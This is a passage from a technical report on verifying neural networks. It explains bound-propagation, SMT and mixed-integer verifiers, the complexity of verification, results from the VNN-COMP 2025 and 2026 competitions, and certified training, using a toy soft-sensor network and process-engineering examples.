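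### Using the conditions that define a case

Fast methods such as CROWN and α-CROWN can give loose bounds after the verifier splits, because they still take the minimum over the whole region, including inputs that the split rules out. Suppose the verifier splits the hot-run problem and reaches the case where *h*₁ is inactive and *h*₂ is active. The output is then *x*₁ − *x*₂. This case includes only inputs for which *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at most zero, so the output is at least 2*x*₁, and therefore at least 1.6. Over the whole hot region, however, *x*₁ − *x*₂ can fall to −0.2, so the fast methods give a bound that seems to break the rule. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with such bounds is incomplete, since it can split every neuron and still not reach an answer. They restored completeness by calling a linear-programming solver when the fast method cannot settle a case.

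β-CROWN, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, builds the condition into the bound. Since *x*₁ + *x*₂ is never positive in this case, adding a positive multiple of it to the right-hand side can only lower that side. So for any β of at least zero,

*y* ≥ (*x*₁ − *x*₂) + β(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

With β = 0, this gives −0.2 as before. With β = 1, the flow cancels and the limit is 2*x*₁, which is at least 1.6. The verifier finds good values of β by gradient ascent, as it does for the slopes.

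The same method detects impossible cases. In the hot region, the two neurons can't both be inactive, because *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂ would both have to be at most zero, but their sum, 2*x*₁, is at least 1.6. CROWN would report an output of 0 for this case, which looks like a violation. If β multiplies both conditions, the lower limit becomes 2β*x*₁, which is at least 1.6β and grows without bound as β increases. This can happen only when no input fits the case, so the verifier discards the case. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with β-CROWN is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

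### Relating neurons to each other

Every line so far bounds one neuron at a time. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra inequality that the network always satisfies but the relaxation does not. For the toy network over its full domain, one such cut is

*h*₁ + *h*₂ ≤ *x*₁ + 1

The upper lines allow *x*₁ + 2, so this cut lowers the limit on *y* from 3 to 2, which proves the requirement without splitting. Useful cuts are hard to find in a large network, but a verifier can derive some from cases it has shown to be impossible. In the hot region, for example, once it has ruled out both neurons being inactive, it can add the condition that at least one is active.

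Semidefinite relaxations, which relate neurons through products of pairs of their values, have long given tight limits but been slow to compute. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with a semidefinite verifier that needed two to three hours on a graphics processor for a single property. Newer methods have made the approach competitive. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes semidefinite bounds that, without splitting, outperform two verifiers that do split, β-CROWN and a cutting-plane verifier, on the paper's benchmarks.

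### Zonotopes and star sets

Other verifiers push a whole set of values forward through the network. In a zonotope, each quantity is a fixed number plus multiples of shared terms ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. The toy inputs are *x*₁ = ε₁ and *x*₂ = ε₂, so *z*₁ = ε₁ + ε₂ and *z*₂ = ε₁ − ε₂, both exact. For an unstable ReLU, the verifier can use two parallel lines, here *z*/2 and *z*/2 + 1, and add a new term to cover the gap between them:

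*h*₁ = (ε₁ + ε₂)/2 + 1/2 + ε₃/2

*h*₂ = (ε₁ − ε₂)/2 + 1/2 + ε₄/2

The sum is *y* = 1 + ε₁ + ε₃/2 + ε₄/2, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit matches the linear method's. The lower limit is worse than the 0 from interval arithmetic, because the lower parallel line drops below zero. Running interval arithmetic as well, and keeping the better limit on each side, can therefore give a tighter range.

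A star set has the same form, but linear constraints can restrict the ε terms. These constraints can represent a ReLU's triangle or split the set exactly where the ReLU switches. For the toy network, exact splitting cuts the square of inputs along its diagonals into four triangles. The output is 2*x*₁ in the right-hand triangle, *x*₁ + *x*₂ in the top one, *x*₁ − *x*₂ in the bottom one and 0 in the left-hand one.

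Exact star sets are particularly useful when a property is false. If the limit were 1.5, most methods would return one violating input, but an exact analysis would return all of them, including every point in the right-hand triangle with *x*₁ above 0.75. An engineer could then see which operating conditions cause the violation. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list finding all violating inputs among the abilities of NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University.

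### One binary variable per ReLU

Instead of writing a special search procedure, developers can hand the problem to a general mixed-integer solver, which handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU gets a variable δ that is 0 if the neuron is inactive and 1 if it is active:

- *h* ≥ 0
- *h* ≥ *z*
- *h* ≤ *u*δ
- *h* ≤ *z* − *l*(1 − δ)
- δ is 0 or 1

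For *h*₁ in the toy network, the third and fourth lines are *h*₁ ≤ 2δ and *h*₁ ≤ *z*₁ + 2(1 − δ). If δ = 0, the first and third lines force *h*₁ to be zero. If δ = 1, the second and fourth force *h*₁ to equal *z*₁. The encoding is therefore exact, and the solver can maximise *y* or search for a point where *y* exceeds 2.5.

The solver starts by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the third and fourth lines then gives 2*h*₁ ≤ *z*₁ + 2, which is the upper line *h*₁ ≤ *z*₁/2 + 1 again, so the solver's first answer is 3. It then fixes δ for one neuron at a time, and can go through the same three cases as before.

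Loose values of *l* and *u* make the search much harder. If both toy neurons used −10 and 10, the solver's first limit on *y* would be 11 instead of 3. MIPVerify, described in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017), first computes *l* and *u* with interval arithmetic and uses linear programming only where tighter values would help. It verified properties of networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. Its worst-case running time still grows exponentially, but with the number of unstable ReLUs rather than the total, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

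### Reluplex, Marabou and NeuralSAT

Satisfiability solvers look for an assignment of true and false values that meets a set of logical conditions. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines a satisfiability solver with a solver for arithmetic. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied this approach to networks in *Reluplex*. Their method gives each ReLU two variables, *b* for its input and *f* for its output, and allows them to temporarily violate the condition *f* = max(0, *b*) during the search.

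Suppose the engineers had required the toy output to be at most 1.5. A search in the style of Reluplex would look for a violation like this:

1. Every variable starts at zero. The solver raises *y* to 1.6 and, to keep *y* = *f*₁ + *f*₂, raises *f*₁ to 1.6.
2. *f*₁ now disagrees with *b*₁, which is still zero. The solver raises *b*₁ to 1.6 by setting *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.6.
3. This makes *b*₂ equal to 0.4, so *f*₂ must be 0.4 as well, and *y* becomes 2.

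Every condition now holds, so *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0.6 is a counterexample, and the solver found it without splitting. With the real limit of 2.5, the repairs would never succeed. Reluplex splits on a ReLU only after repairing it several times. Katz and colleagues set the number of repairs to five when they tested it on 300-ReLU networks for an aircraft collision avoidance system. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others.

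The satisfiability solver tracks which neurons the search has assumed to be active or inactive. When these assumptions lead to a contradiction, the solver identifies which of them caused it. If the contradiction appears after eight nested splits but already follows from the first five, the solver can undo the last three at once. It can also record the contradictory combination as a rule, such as "*h*₁ and *h*₂ are never both inactive" in the hot region, and skip every later case that violates it.

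*Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes Marabou, Reluplex's successor, which began as a complete rewrite. Engineers often ask a verifier a series of similar questions, for example to find the largest sensor error that a soft sensor can tolerate. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) extended Marabou to reuse its rules from one question to the next, which made it up to 1.9 times faster. Reusing the rules is sound if the new input region lies inside the old one and the new question covers no additional kinds of violation, because a combination that is impossible in a large region is also impossible in any part of it.

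NeuralSAT uses the same kind of logical search but checks each case with fast approximate bounds. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, describe how it learns rules from contradictions and keeps them when it periodically restarts the search.

### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

A verifier can also divide the input region into smaller boxes. To prove that *y* is at most 2.5 in the toy example, it first halves the domain by temperature. In the cold half, where *x*₁ is at most zero, *z*₁ and *z*₂ range only from −2 to 1, so the upper lines are lower and *y* is at most 1.33. In the hot half the limit is 2.67, which is too high, so the verifier splits that half by flow. In each quarter one neuron is stable and the limit is 2.5. The proof needs three boxes, the same as the number of cases when splitting neurons.

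Splitting inputs does worse when the requirement is stricter. *h*₂ switches on and off along a line that runs through the corner *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1. For a box of side *s* at that corner, the verifier's limit on *y* is 2 + *s*/2. To prove that *y* is at most 2.1, the verifier has to shrink this box to a side of 0.2 or less. To prove that *y* is at most 2, it would have to keep splitting inputs forever. Splitting neurons proves this with the same three cases as before.

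The number of inputs matters even more. Halving every input once gives 4 boxes for the toy network, 64 for a network with six inputs and more than two million billion for the catalyst-selection network with 51. The computation needed when splitting neurons instead depends mainly on how many are unstable. Splitting inputs therefore works best for networks with few inputs and many unstable neurons. Quite a few process surrogates fit this description, such as the hydrogen flowsheet model with two inputs. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research organisation CEA, splits inputs for small networks and ReLUs for larger ones.

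Smooth activations are another reason to split inputs. A ReLU has two straight pieces, so a verifier that has split every unstable ReLU has only linear problems left. This is why β-CROWN with branch and bound, mixed-integer encodings and Reluplex are all complete for ReLU networks. Splitting never makes a tanh exactly linear, because its curve has no straight pieces. But the bounding lines fit the curve more closely as the input boxes shrink, so a verifier can eventually prove any limit that the network meets with some margin. It may never settle a limit that the network only just meets. This guarantee is weaker than completeness, but the difference seldom matters for the many small tanh and sigmoid networks in process engineering if engineers can leave a small margin in the limits they set.

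A verifier that runs out of time while splitting can still report the bound it has proved so far. If it had stopped after halving the toy domain by temperature, it would have proved that *y* is at most 2.67.

### Looking for a counterexample first

If the upper limit is too high, the property may still be true, since the excess may come from the relaxation. A single input that violates the property proves it false, so many verifiers start with an attack, a quick search for such a counterexample. The usual method is projected gradient descent, which starts from some input and finds the small change that would bring the output closest to a violation. It takes a step in that direction, moves the input back to the edge of the region if it has left, and repeats.

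Suppose again that the limit is 1.5, and the attack starts at *x*₁ = 0.5, *x*₂ = 0.2, where *y* = 1.0. Both neurons are active, so *y* = 2*x*₁ nearby, and the attack raises the temperature. One step of 0.5 reaches *x*₁ = 1, where *y* = 2, a counterexample. If the attack starts at *x*₁ = −0.5, *x*₂ = 0.2, both neurons are inactive and no small change to the inputs affects *y*, so the attack gets stuck. Attacks therefore usually try several starting points.

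An attack's failure to find a violation does not prove that none exists. Ladner and colleagues include a tool, SobolBox, that samples the input region, improves on the most promising points, and reports a property as proved if the outputs it has found stay within the limit. Its developer states that such answers are unsound. Attacks are still informative when combined with a sound method. If an attack on the toy network finds an output of 2 and the linear method proves a limit of 3, the true maximum is between 2 and 3.

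### How current tools combine these methods

Most tools now combine several of these techniques. The table is based on the descriptions by Ladner and colleagues, Elsaleh and colleagues, and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

| Tool | How it computes limits | What it splits |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Backward linear bounds with optimised slopes, split conditions and cuts; a mixed-integer solver for some smaller networks | Neurons or inputs |
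| NeuralSAT | Approximate bounds inside a satisfiability search | Neurons |
| PyRAT | Several kinds of zonotope | Inputs for small networks, ReLUs for large ones |
| nnenum | Star sets, zonotopes and linear bounds | ReLUs |
| Marabou | Linear programming and bound propagation, with a satisfiability solver | Neurons |

A newer tool, vibecheck, combines linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer solving and branch and bound. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

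SuperSimple, from RWTH Aachen University, is deliberately basic. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them settles the question. Its developer wanted to show how much a user can verify without specialist knowledge or a large computer. For the toy network, it would easily prove the hot-run rule. It would return "unknown" for the requirement that *y* be at most 2.5, because no counterexample exists and no choice of slopes brings the upper limit below 3.

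## How the cost of a proof grows with the network and the question

Each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases in a proof, although verifiers usually avoid most of this growth by settling many cases at once. There are good theoretical reasons to think that no method can do this for every network, but measurements show that many networks, especially those with few inputs, are much easier to verify than the worst case.

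### A logic puzzle inside a network

In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore also be used to solve a large family of famous problems quickly, which nobody knows how to do. The proof starts from one of these problems, 3-SAT, which consists of a list of three-term conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". The solver must find values that make every condition true, or show that none exist.

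A small network can encode any such puzzle. The version below needs as many neurons as the networks in SAT ReLU, a set of 100 encoded puzzles that Kaulen and colleagues describe in their report on VNN-COMP 2025:

- Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
- Each condition becomes a hidden neuron that outputs 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. For "*a* or *b* or not *c*", this is ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*), which is 1 when *c* is true and the other two are false.
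- The output *y*₁ is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every condition is true.
- An input of 0.5 is neither true nor false, so each variable gets two more neurons, which compute ReLU(*a*) − ReLU(2*a* − 1). This is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The output *y*₂ is the sum over all variables.

The property to verify is that no input gives both *y*₁ ≥ 1 and *y*₂ ≤ 0. A counterexample is a solution to the puzzle, and a certificate proves that the puzzle has no solution. The network grows only in proportion to the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every such puzzle quickly.

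In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem stays hard for networks with a single hidden layer. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, smooth activations such as tanh make the problem at least as hard, but researchers don't yet know exactly how hard.

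Finding an approximate answer is also hard. Suppose the network instead has one output, which adds up the false conditions and a penalty for in-between inputs. If the penalty is heavy enough, the lowest possible output is 0 when the puzzle has a solution and at least 1 when it has none. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 1,000 widens that gap to at least 1,000, so a method that could always find the minimum to within 400 would still solve every puzzle. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result, that finding the smallest input change that alters a classification is hard even if the answer may be wrong by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

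### The limit of bounding neurons one at a time

Fast methods such as CROWN avoid this computation by sometimes returning "unknown". They rely on convex shapes, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. The triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's bent graph, so any convex method that treats the toy network's two neurons separately must allow an output of 3, as the triangle relaxation did.

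In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that this limit applies to a broad family of methods, including CROWN and linear programming with triangles. They used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best result that any method in the family could give for a range of image classifiers. That result was not much better than what methods needing less computation already achieved, and a wide gap remained between the input changes that the methods could prove harmless and those that attacks could exploit.

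A verifier can overcome the barrier by splitting into cases or by bounding several neurons jointly, as the cut *h*₁ + *h*₂ ≤ *x*₁ + 1 does for the toy network. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) develops joint bounds for small groups of ReLUs. Redesigning the network does not always help. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) proves that some functions, even ones as simple as the larger of two inputs, cannot be computed by any ReLU network that single-neuron relaxations can analyse exactly.

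### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps is equivalent to a deeper network with one copy of its layers for each step. The phthalic anhydride model has 128 ReLUs, so running it for ten steps gives 1,280 ReLUs. If the plant supplies new readings at every step, the model's three inputs become 30. The bounds also loosen with each step. *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1995) showed that recurrent networks with exact arithmetic can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can answer every question about such networks if the number of steps has no limit.

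Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are hard to verify because their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and straight lines fit a product less tightly than they fit a ReLU. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a transformer accepts at least one input. That result relies on inputs of unlimited length, so it does not rule out verifying a model that reads a fixed window of sensor data.

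α,β-CROWN and PyRAT accept both kinds of network. There is little evidence of how well they handle recurrent ones, since Kaulen and colleagues list none among the 25 benchmarks of the 2025 competition.

### Why a small network can be easy anyway

NP-completeness describes how the worst case grows across all networks. It does not set a minimum time for any particular one, and a simple count shows how far a small network can be from the worst case. Each ReLU in a single hidden layer switches along a flat cut through the input space. With *n* ReLUs and *d* inputs, the cuts make at most this many pieces, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*:

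C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *d*)

Within each piece the network is linear, so a linear program settles it. The count limits the number of on-off patterns that can actually occur:

| ReLUs in one hidden layer | Inputs | Conceivable patterns | Patterns that can occur, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1,024 | 176 |
| 60 | 2 | about 10¹⁸ | 1,831 |
| 60 | 6 | about 10¹⁸ | 56 million |

The stirred-tank model has the dimensions in the top row, though it uses tanh. If it used ReLUs, a computer could simply check every piece one by one. Adding layers increases the number of pieces, but if the number of inputs and layers is fixed, the number of pieces grows as a power of the number of neurons, not exponentially. This limit doesn't apply to the encoded puzzles, because they need a new input for every variable.

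Verifiers can often solve even those puzzles. The 100 puzzles in SAT ReLU have between 2 and 100 variables each. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA (a verifier from the Technical University of Munich that uses zonotopes) each solved all of them, while PyRAT solved 59 and nnenum 44. Manino, who designed the set, generated the puzzles at random, and random puzzles of this size are usually far from the worst case.

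### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

VNN-COMP measures what verifiers achieve in a limited time. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a group of related instances whose time limits add up to at most six hours. In 2025, a correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earned nothing. The organisers scaled the points on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100. Each team chose one of three equally priced Amazon cloud machines, two with a graphics processor and one without, which had more CPU cores. The 16 benchmarks that at least half the teams voted for formed the regular track, and the other nine formed an extended track.

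α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,567 points out of a possible 1,600. NeuralSAT followed with 1,430, PyRAT with 1,228, CORA with 987, NNV with 796, nnenum with 740 and SobolBox with 593. Rounding errors can make a counterexample valid on one machine and invalid on another, so Kaulen and colleagues also scored the results with a small tolerance. α,β-CROWN then received the full 1,600, which means that no tool beat it on any regular benchmark. NNV fell behind nnenum, because 19 of the proofs it had reported for image classifiers now counted as wrong.

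A high share of solved instances therefore means little if the tool is unsound. In SoundnessBench, a benchmark of 50 properties that are all false by design, CORA reported 18 as proved and NeuralSAT reported 12. The organisers recorded no wrong answers for α,β-CROWN, so the table below uses its results. "Inputs" counts only the numbers that can vary independently.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances solved |
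|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% |
| Networks rewritten to be harder (ReluSplitter) | 13,000–625,000 | 5–3,000 | 77.7% |
| Image classifiers from the CORA team | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 85.0% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% |
| Power-grid optimisation | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 91.3% |
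| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 95.6% |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 99.0% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 100% |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 100% |
| Database and video-streaming models | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
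| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 100% |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 100% |

α,β-CROWN also solved 84.7% of the instances for an object detector and every instance in the remaining nine benchmarks, one of which is a Collins Aerospace model that predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts. Across the regular track it solved 2,575 of 2,699 instances, or 95%, although 1,080 of those came from the sentence classifiers alone. "Solved" can also mean refuted. All 43 of its answers on traffic signs were counterexamples.

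The 2026 competition, which concluded in Lisbon in July, was larger, with 13 tools and 3,618 instances in 24 regular and six extended benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won again, ahead of vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT, NNV and CORA. SuperSimple, which never splits a problem into cases, came ninth, ahead of nnenum and three other tools. Its rank somewhat overstates its performance, because the total score favors tools that enter more benchmarks, and SuperSimple entered all of them while nnenum entered only 12. The extended track gained 50 questions about the monotonicity of the ACAS Xu networks, a property that also matters for a soft sensor in a control loop.

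### Why parameter counts mislead

The table shows no tendency for networks with more parameters to be harder to verify. The cGAN networks take a distance and four noise values, generate a picture of a vehicle at that distance, and then estimate the distance from the picture. They have up to 68 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT each solved every instance. The ViT networks have fewer than 80,000 parameters, but the best tool solved less than two-thirds of their instances. This is partly because the ViT benchmark excludes instances that a simple method could settle. Architecture cannot fully explain the difference, since some of the cGAN networks also contain vision transformers.

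The number of inputs probably explains more, because splitting the input region is practical with five inputs and hopeless with 3,072.

By this measure, most of the process networks tabulated at the start of this report are at the easy end, with three to nine inputs. ACAS Xu, with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, has more neurons than any of them. Early verifiers took seconds to days on its instances and never finished some. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

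A process network can be harder to verify than it looks, for two reasons. First, some soft sensors read a history of each measurement, so five instruments at 20 past moments make 100 inputs. Second, the properties most useful to a plant tend to cover the whole operating domain. The competition benchmark cersyve tests properties of this kind, which must hold for every state of a small control system. Its networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 instances, but NeuralSAT solved 10, PyRAT eight and NNV only three.

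### Using a verifier without its developers

Competition teams know the benchmarks in advance and tune their tools for them, and a plant engineer cannot expect to tune them as well. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) ran complete verifiers as a practitioner would, using each tool as supplied. They checked the local robustness of 79 image classifiers, 41 for handwritten digits and 38 for small colour photographs. The checks took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

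No verifier was best on all instances, and the strong ones often solved different problems. König and colleagues found the same in the 2022 competition results, where nnenum and another tool, PeregriNN, performed similarly overall on fully connected networks, but each solved many instances that the other could not. An engineer whose first tool times out should therefore try another. Running several at once and stopping at the first answer is simple, but it uses more computing power and could give a wrong answer if one of the tools is unsound.

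The study also found that most verifiers supported only ReLU networks. This is a bigger obstacle for process engineers than network size, since five of the seven networks in the opening table use tanh or sigmoid. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT do handle smooth activations. The study tested only image classifiers, however, so its results are weak evidence of which tool would work best on a soft sensor.

### Adding more processors

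Verifying a large network can use up the available memory before it reaches the time limit. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* tests two ways of splitting the work across two GPUs, both already used to train large models.

Tensor parallelism divides both the network's weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds among processors. For a network with one very wide hidden layer, this cut the memory needed on each processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, it used interval arithmetic for some hidden neurons, and the limits loosened by up to about 6 for a network with four layers and by almost 800 for one with six. Limits that loose were still sound but would rarely be tight enough to prove anything.

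Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the weights among processors, and each processor briefly reassembles a layer when it needs it. The bounds were identical to those from a single processor, and peak memory fell by 34–39% for wide networks. This saving disappeared in branch and bound because the verifier stores separate slopes for every neuron in every open case. For a network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, these slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes.

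Memory is unlikely to limit the verification of a process network. A network with 60 ReLUs and one output needs about a megabyte to hold slopes for 4,096 cases at once. More processors would shorten the wait, but one more round of splitting can double the number of cases, which cancels the gain from doubling the processors. Extra processors help more when an engineer has many separate questions, because each core can work on a different one.

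### What makes one question harder than another

The cost of a proof depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on the total number, and the number of unstable neurons depends on the region as well as the network. At *x*₁ = 0.5, *x*₂ = 0.2, the toy network's ReLUs, *h*₁ and *h*₂, receive 0.7 and 0.3. If each input can change by up to ε, each of these values can change by up to 2ε. For ε up to 0.15, both neurons stay active, so the network is linear throughout the region and the verifier doesn't need to split the problem into cases. *h*₂ becomes unstable above 0.15, and *h*₁ above 0.35. A question may therefore take a fraction of a second to settle for changes within instrument noise, but hours for the whole operating domain. Small regions also help to explain the perfect score on VGG-16 despite its 138 million parameters, since some of its instances change only a single pixel.

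The ReluSplitter benchmark isolates the effect of unstable neurons. Its designers, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, took networks from earlier competitions and rewrote them so that they compute the same function with more unstable neurons. Suppose a ReLU's input *z* always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is stable and its output is simply *z*, but a network can also compute *z* as

2 + ReLU(*z* − 2) − ReLU(2 − *z*)

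Both of the new ReLUs are unstable, so the verifier now has to enclose two bends that cancel out, even though the function, the region and the property are the same. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of this benchmark, PyRAT 35.0% and nnenum 10.9%, even with time limits three times as long for the rewritten networks.

The kind of nonlinearity in a network affects how tight the bounds are and which tools can be used. The power-grid benchmark includes sines, cosines and squares as well as ReLUs, and only four of the seven tools scored on it, including SobolBox, whose proofs are unsound. α,β-CROWN solved 91.3% of the instances and PyRAT 56.5%. On another benchmark, whose networks combine ReLUs with sigmoids and have 792 inputs, three tools solved every instance, so smooth functions are not always an obstacle.

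A proof may also take much less computation if engineers can accept a looser limit in the property. For example, proving a limit of 3 on the toy output would require no splitting.

Training can change how long verification takes, even when the architecture and the number of inputs stay the same. Ladner and colleagues include results for α,β-CROWN on image classifiers trained to be provably robust, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. The verifier timed out on 14.3% of 10,000 properties for one wide network trained and tested for pixel changes of up to 2/255. For a network of the same design, trained and tested for changes four times as large, it timed out on only 1.3%. A larger region would normally make verification harder, so the training must have more than offset this.

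## Networks designed to be easy to certify, and the accuracy they give up

A verifier normally has to work with whatever weights training produced. Developers can instead build a network so that proofs about it are short. They can train it on guaranteed bounds, cap how fast its output can change as its input changes, fix whether raising an input raises or lowers the output, or average its output over random noise. All of these restrict what the network can learn, so they may reduce accuracy.

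### Training on guaranteed bounds

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. Certified training computes the loss on the worst output that the bounds allow for inputs in a small box around each training example.

At *x*₁ = 0.5, *x*₂ = 0.2, the toy soft sensor's output is 1.0. Suppose the laboratory also measured 1.0, so the ordinary squared error is zero. If each input can change by up to 0.1, interval arithmetic bounds the output between 0.6 and 1.4, and the certified loss is 0.4² = 0.16. The true range is only 0.8 to 1.2, so part of this loss comes from loose bounds. Training can reduce the certified loss by making the network less sensitive or its bounds tighter.

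The toy network's bounds are loose because the flow enters its two neurons with opposite signs. A network that computes 2·ReLU(*x*₁) avoids this. Interval arithmetic gives its exact range over the whole operating domain, 0 to 2, which immediately proves that the output stays below the limit of 2.5. The proof is short because this network ignores the flow, but that omission can also make its predictions less accurate. If the toy network predicts the impurity correctly, the simpler one is off by 1 at *x*₁ = 0, *x*₂ = 1.

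Interval bounds are the loosest in common use, but they work best for training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report that networks trained on tighter linear bounds consistently do worse. They cite earlier research that attributes this to jumps in the loss. CROWN, for example, gives an unstable ReLU a lower line of slope 1 if *u* is larger than −*l*, and of slope 0 otherwise. With *l* = −2, a tiny change in the weights that moves *u* from just above 2 to just below it raises the neuron's lower bound from −2 to 0. Interval bounds have no such jumps, and computing them takes about as long as running the network twice. Training on interval bounds also makes them much tighter, so they end up close to the network's true range.

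Starting with a full-sized box can destabilise training, so developers usually enlarge it gradually. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), the box around each image grows from nothing to its full size over the first 100 of 200 passes through the data.

### Mixing bounds with attacks

Interval bounds overstate the worst case, while attacks understate it because they may miss the most harmful input. Newer methods aim for something in between. MTL-IBP computes both losses and adds them:

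loss = α × (loss on interval bounds) + (1 − α) × (loss under attack)

SABR uses an attack to find a harmful input, then computes interval bounds for a small box around that input instead of for the whole region. Its training loss is therefore no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. Any certificate is still sound, because a verifier checks the finished network.

Melis and colleagues' own method, AD-CERT, starts with a teacher network trained only against attacks. A student network then learns to give the same answers under attack as the teacher gives on unmodified images, and its loss also includes the interval bounds. In one experiment, Melis and colleagues reduced the weight α on the interval bounds from 0.05 to 0.0005. As α fell, accuracy on unmodified images rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

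The teachers, which had no interval training, were almost impossible to certify. One of them classified 72% of small colour photographs correctly under a strong attack, but α,β-CROWN could not verify any of the first ten images it tried, with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

### The accuracy cost on images

Researchers report both ordinary and certified accuracy for these networks. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy counts only the correctly classified images for which a verifier also proves that no permitted change alters the answer. A permitted change of 8/255 means each colour value can move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of its range, which is comparable to the error of many plant instruments.

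Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) used an automated search to retune four established methods in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. The table shows the highest certified accuracies in their main comparisons and in those of Melis and colleagues. SortNet is an older design with a built-in limit on how fast its output can change, and the other networks use ReLUs.

| Test | Permitted change | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
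|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Interval bounds only, retuned | 98.52% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AD-CERT (best with ReLUs) | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75% | 30.67% |

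Developers can trade some certified accuracy for ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a retuned SABR network reached 81.96% ordinary and 64.11% certified accuracy.

Unprotected classifiers commonly exceed 95% accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, but strong attacks at 8/255 reduce their accuracy to almost zero. The closest case Melis and colleagues measured is a network trained only on unmodified images, though it learned by copying a teacher. It scored 81.32% on unmodified images and 0.52% under attack at 8/255. Its certified accuracy at 8/255 cannot exceed 0.52%, because no sound verifier can certify an image on which an attack succeeds.

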